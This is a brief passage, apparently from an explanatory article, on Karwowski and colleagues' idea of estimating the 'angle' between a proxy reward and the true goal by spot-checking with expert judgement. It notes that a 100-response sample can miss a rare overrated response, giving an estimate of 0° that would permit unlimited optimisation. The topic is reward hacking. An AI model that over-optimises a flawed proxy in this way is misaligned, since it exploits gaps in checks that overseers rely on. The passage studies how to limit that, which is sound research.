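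Karwowski and colleagues suggest that developers could instead estimate the angle by checking some behaviour with an expensive but accurate method, such as expert judgement. Rare errors are a problem here too. The angle for the 1,000 responses is about 18°, but a random check of 100 would probably miss the overrated response and give an estimate of 0°, which would allow unlimited optimisation.
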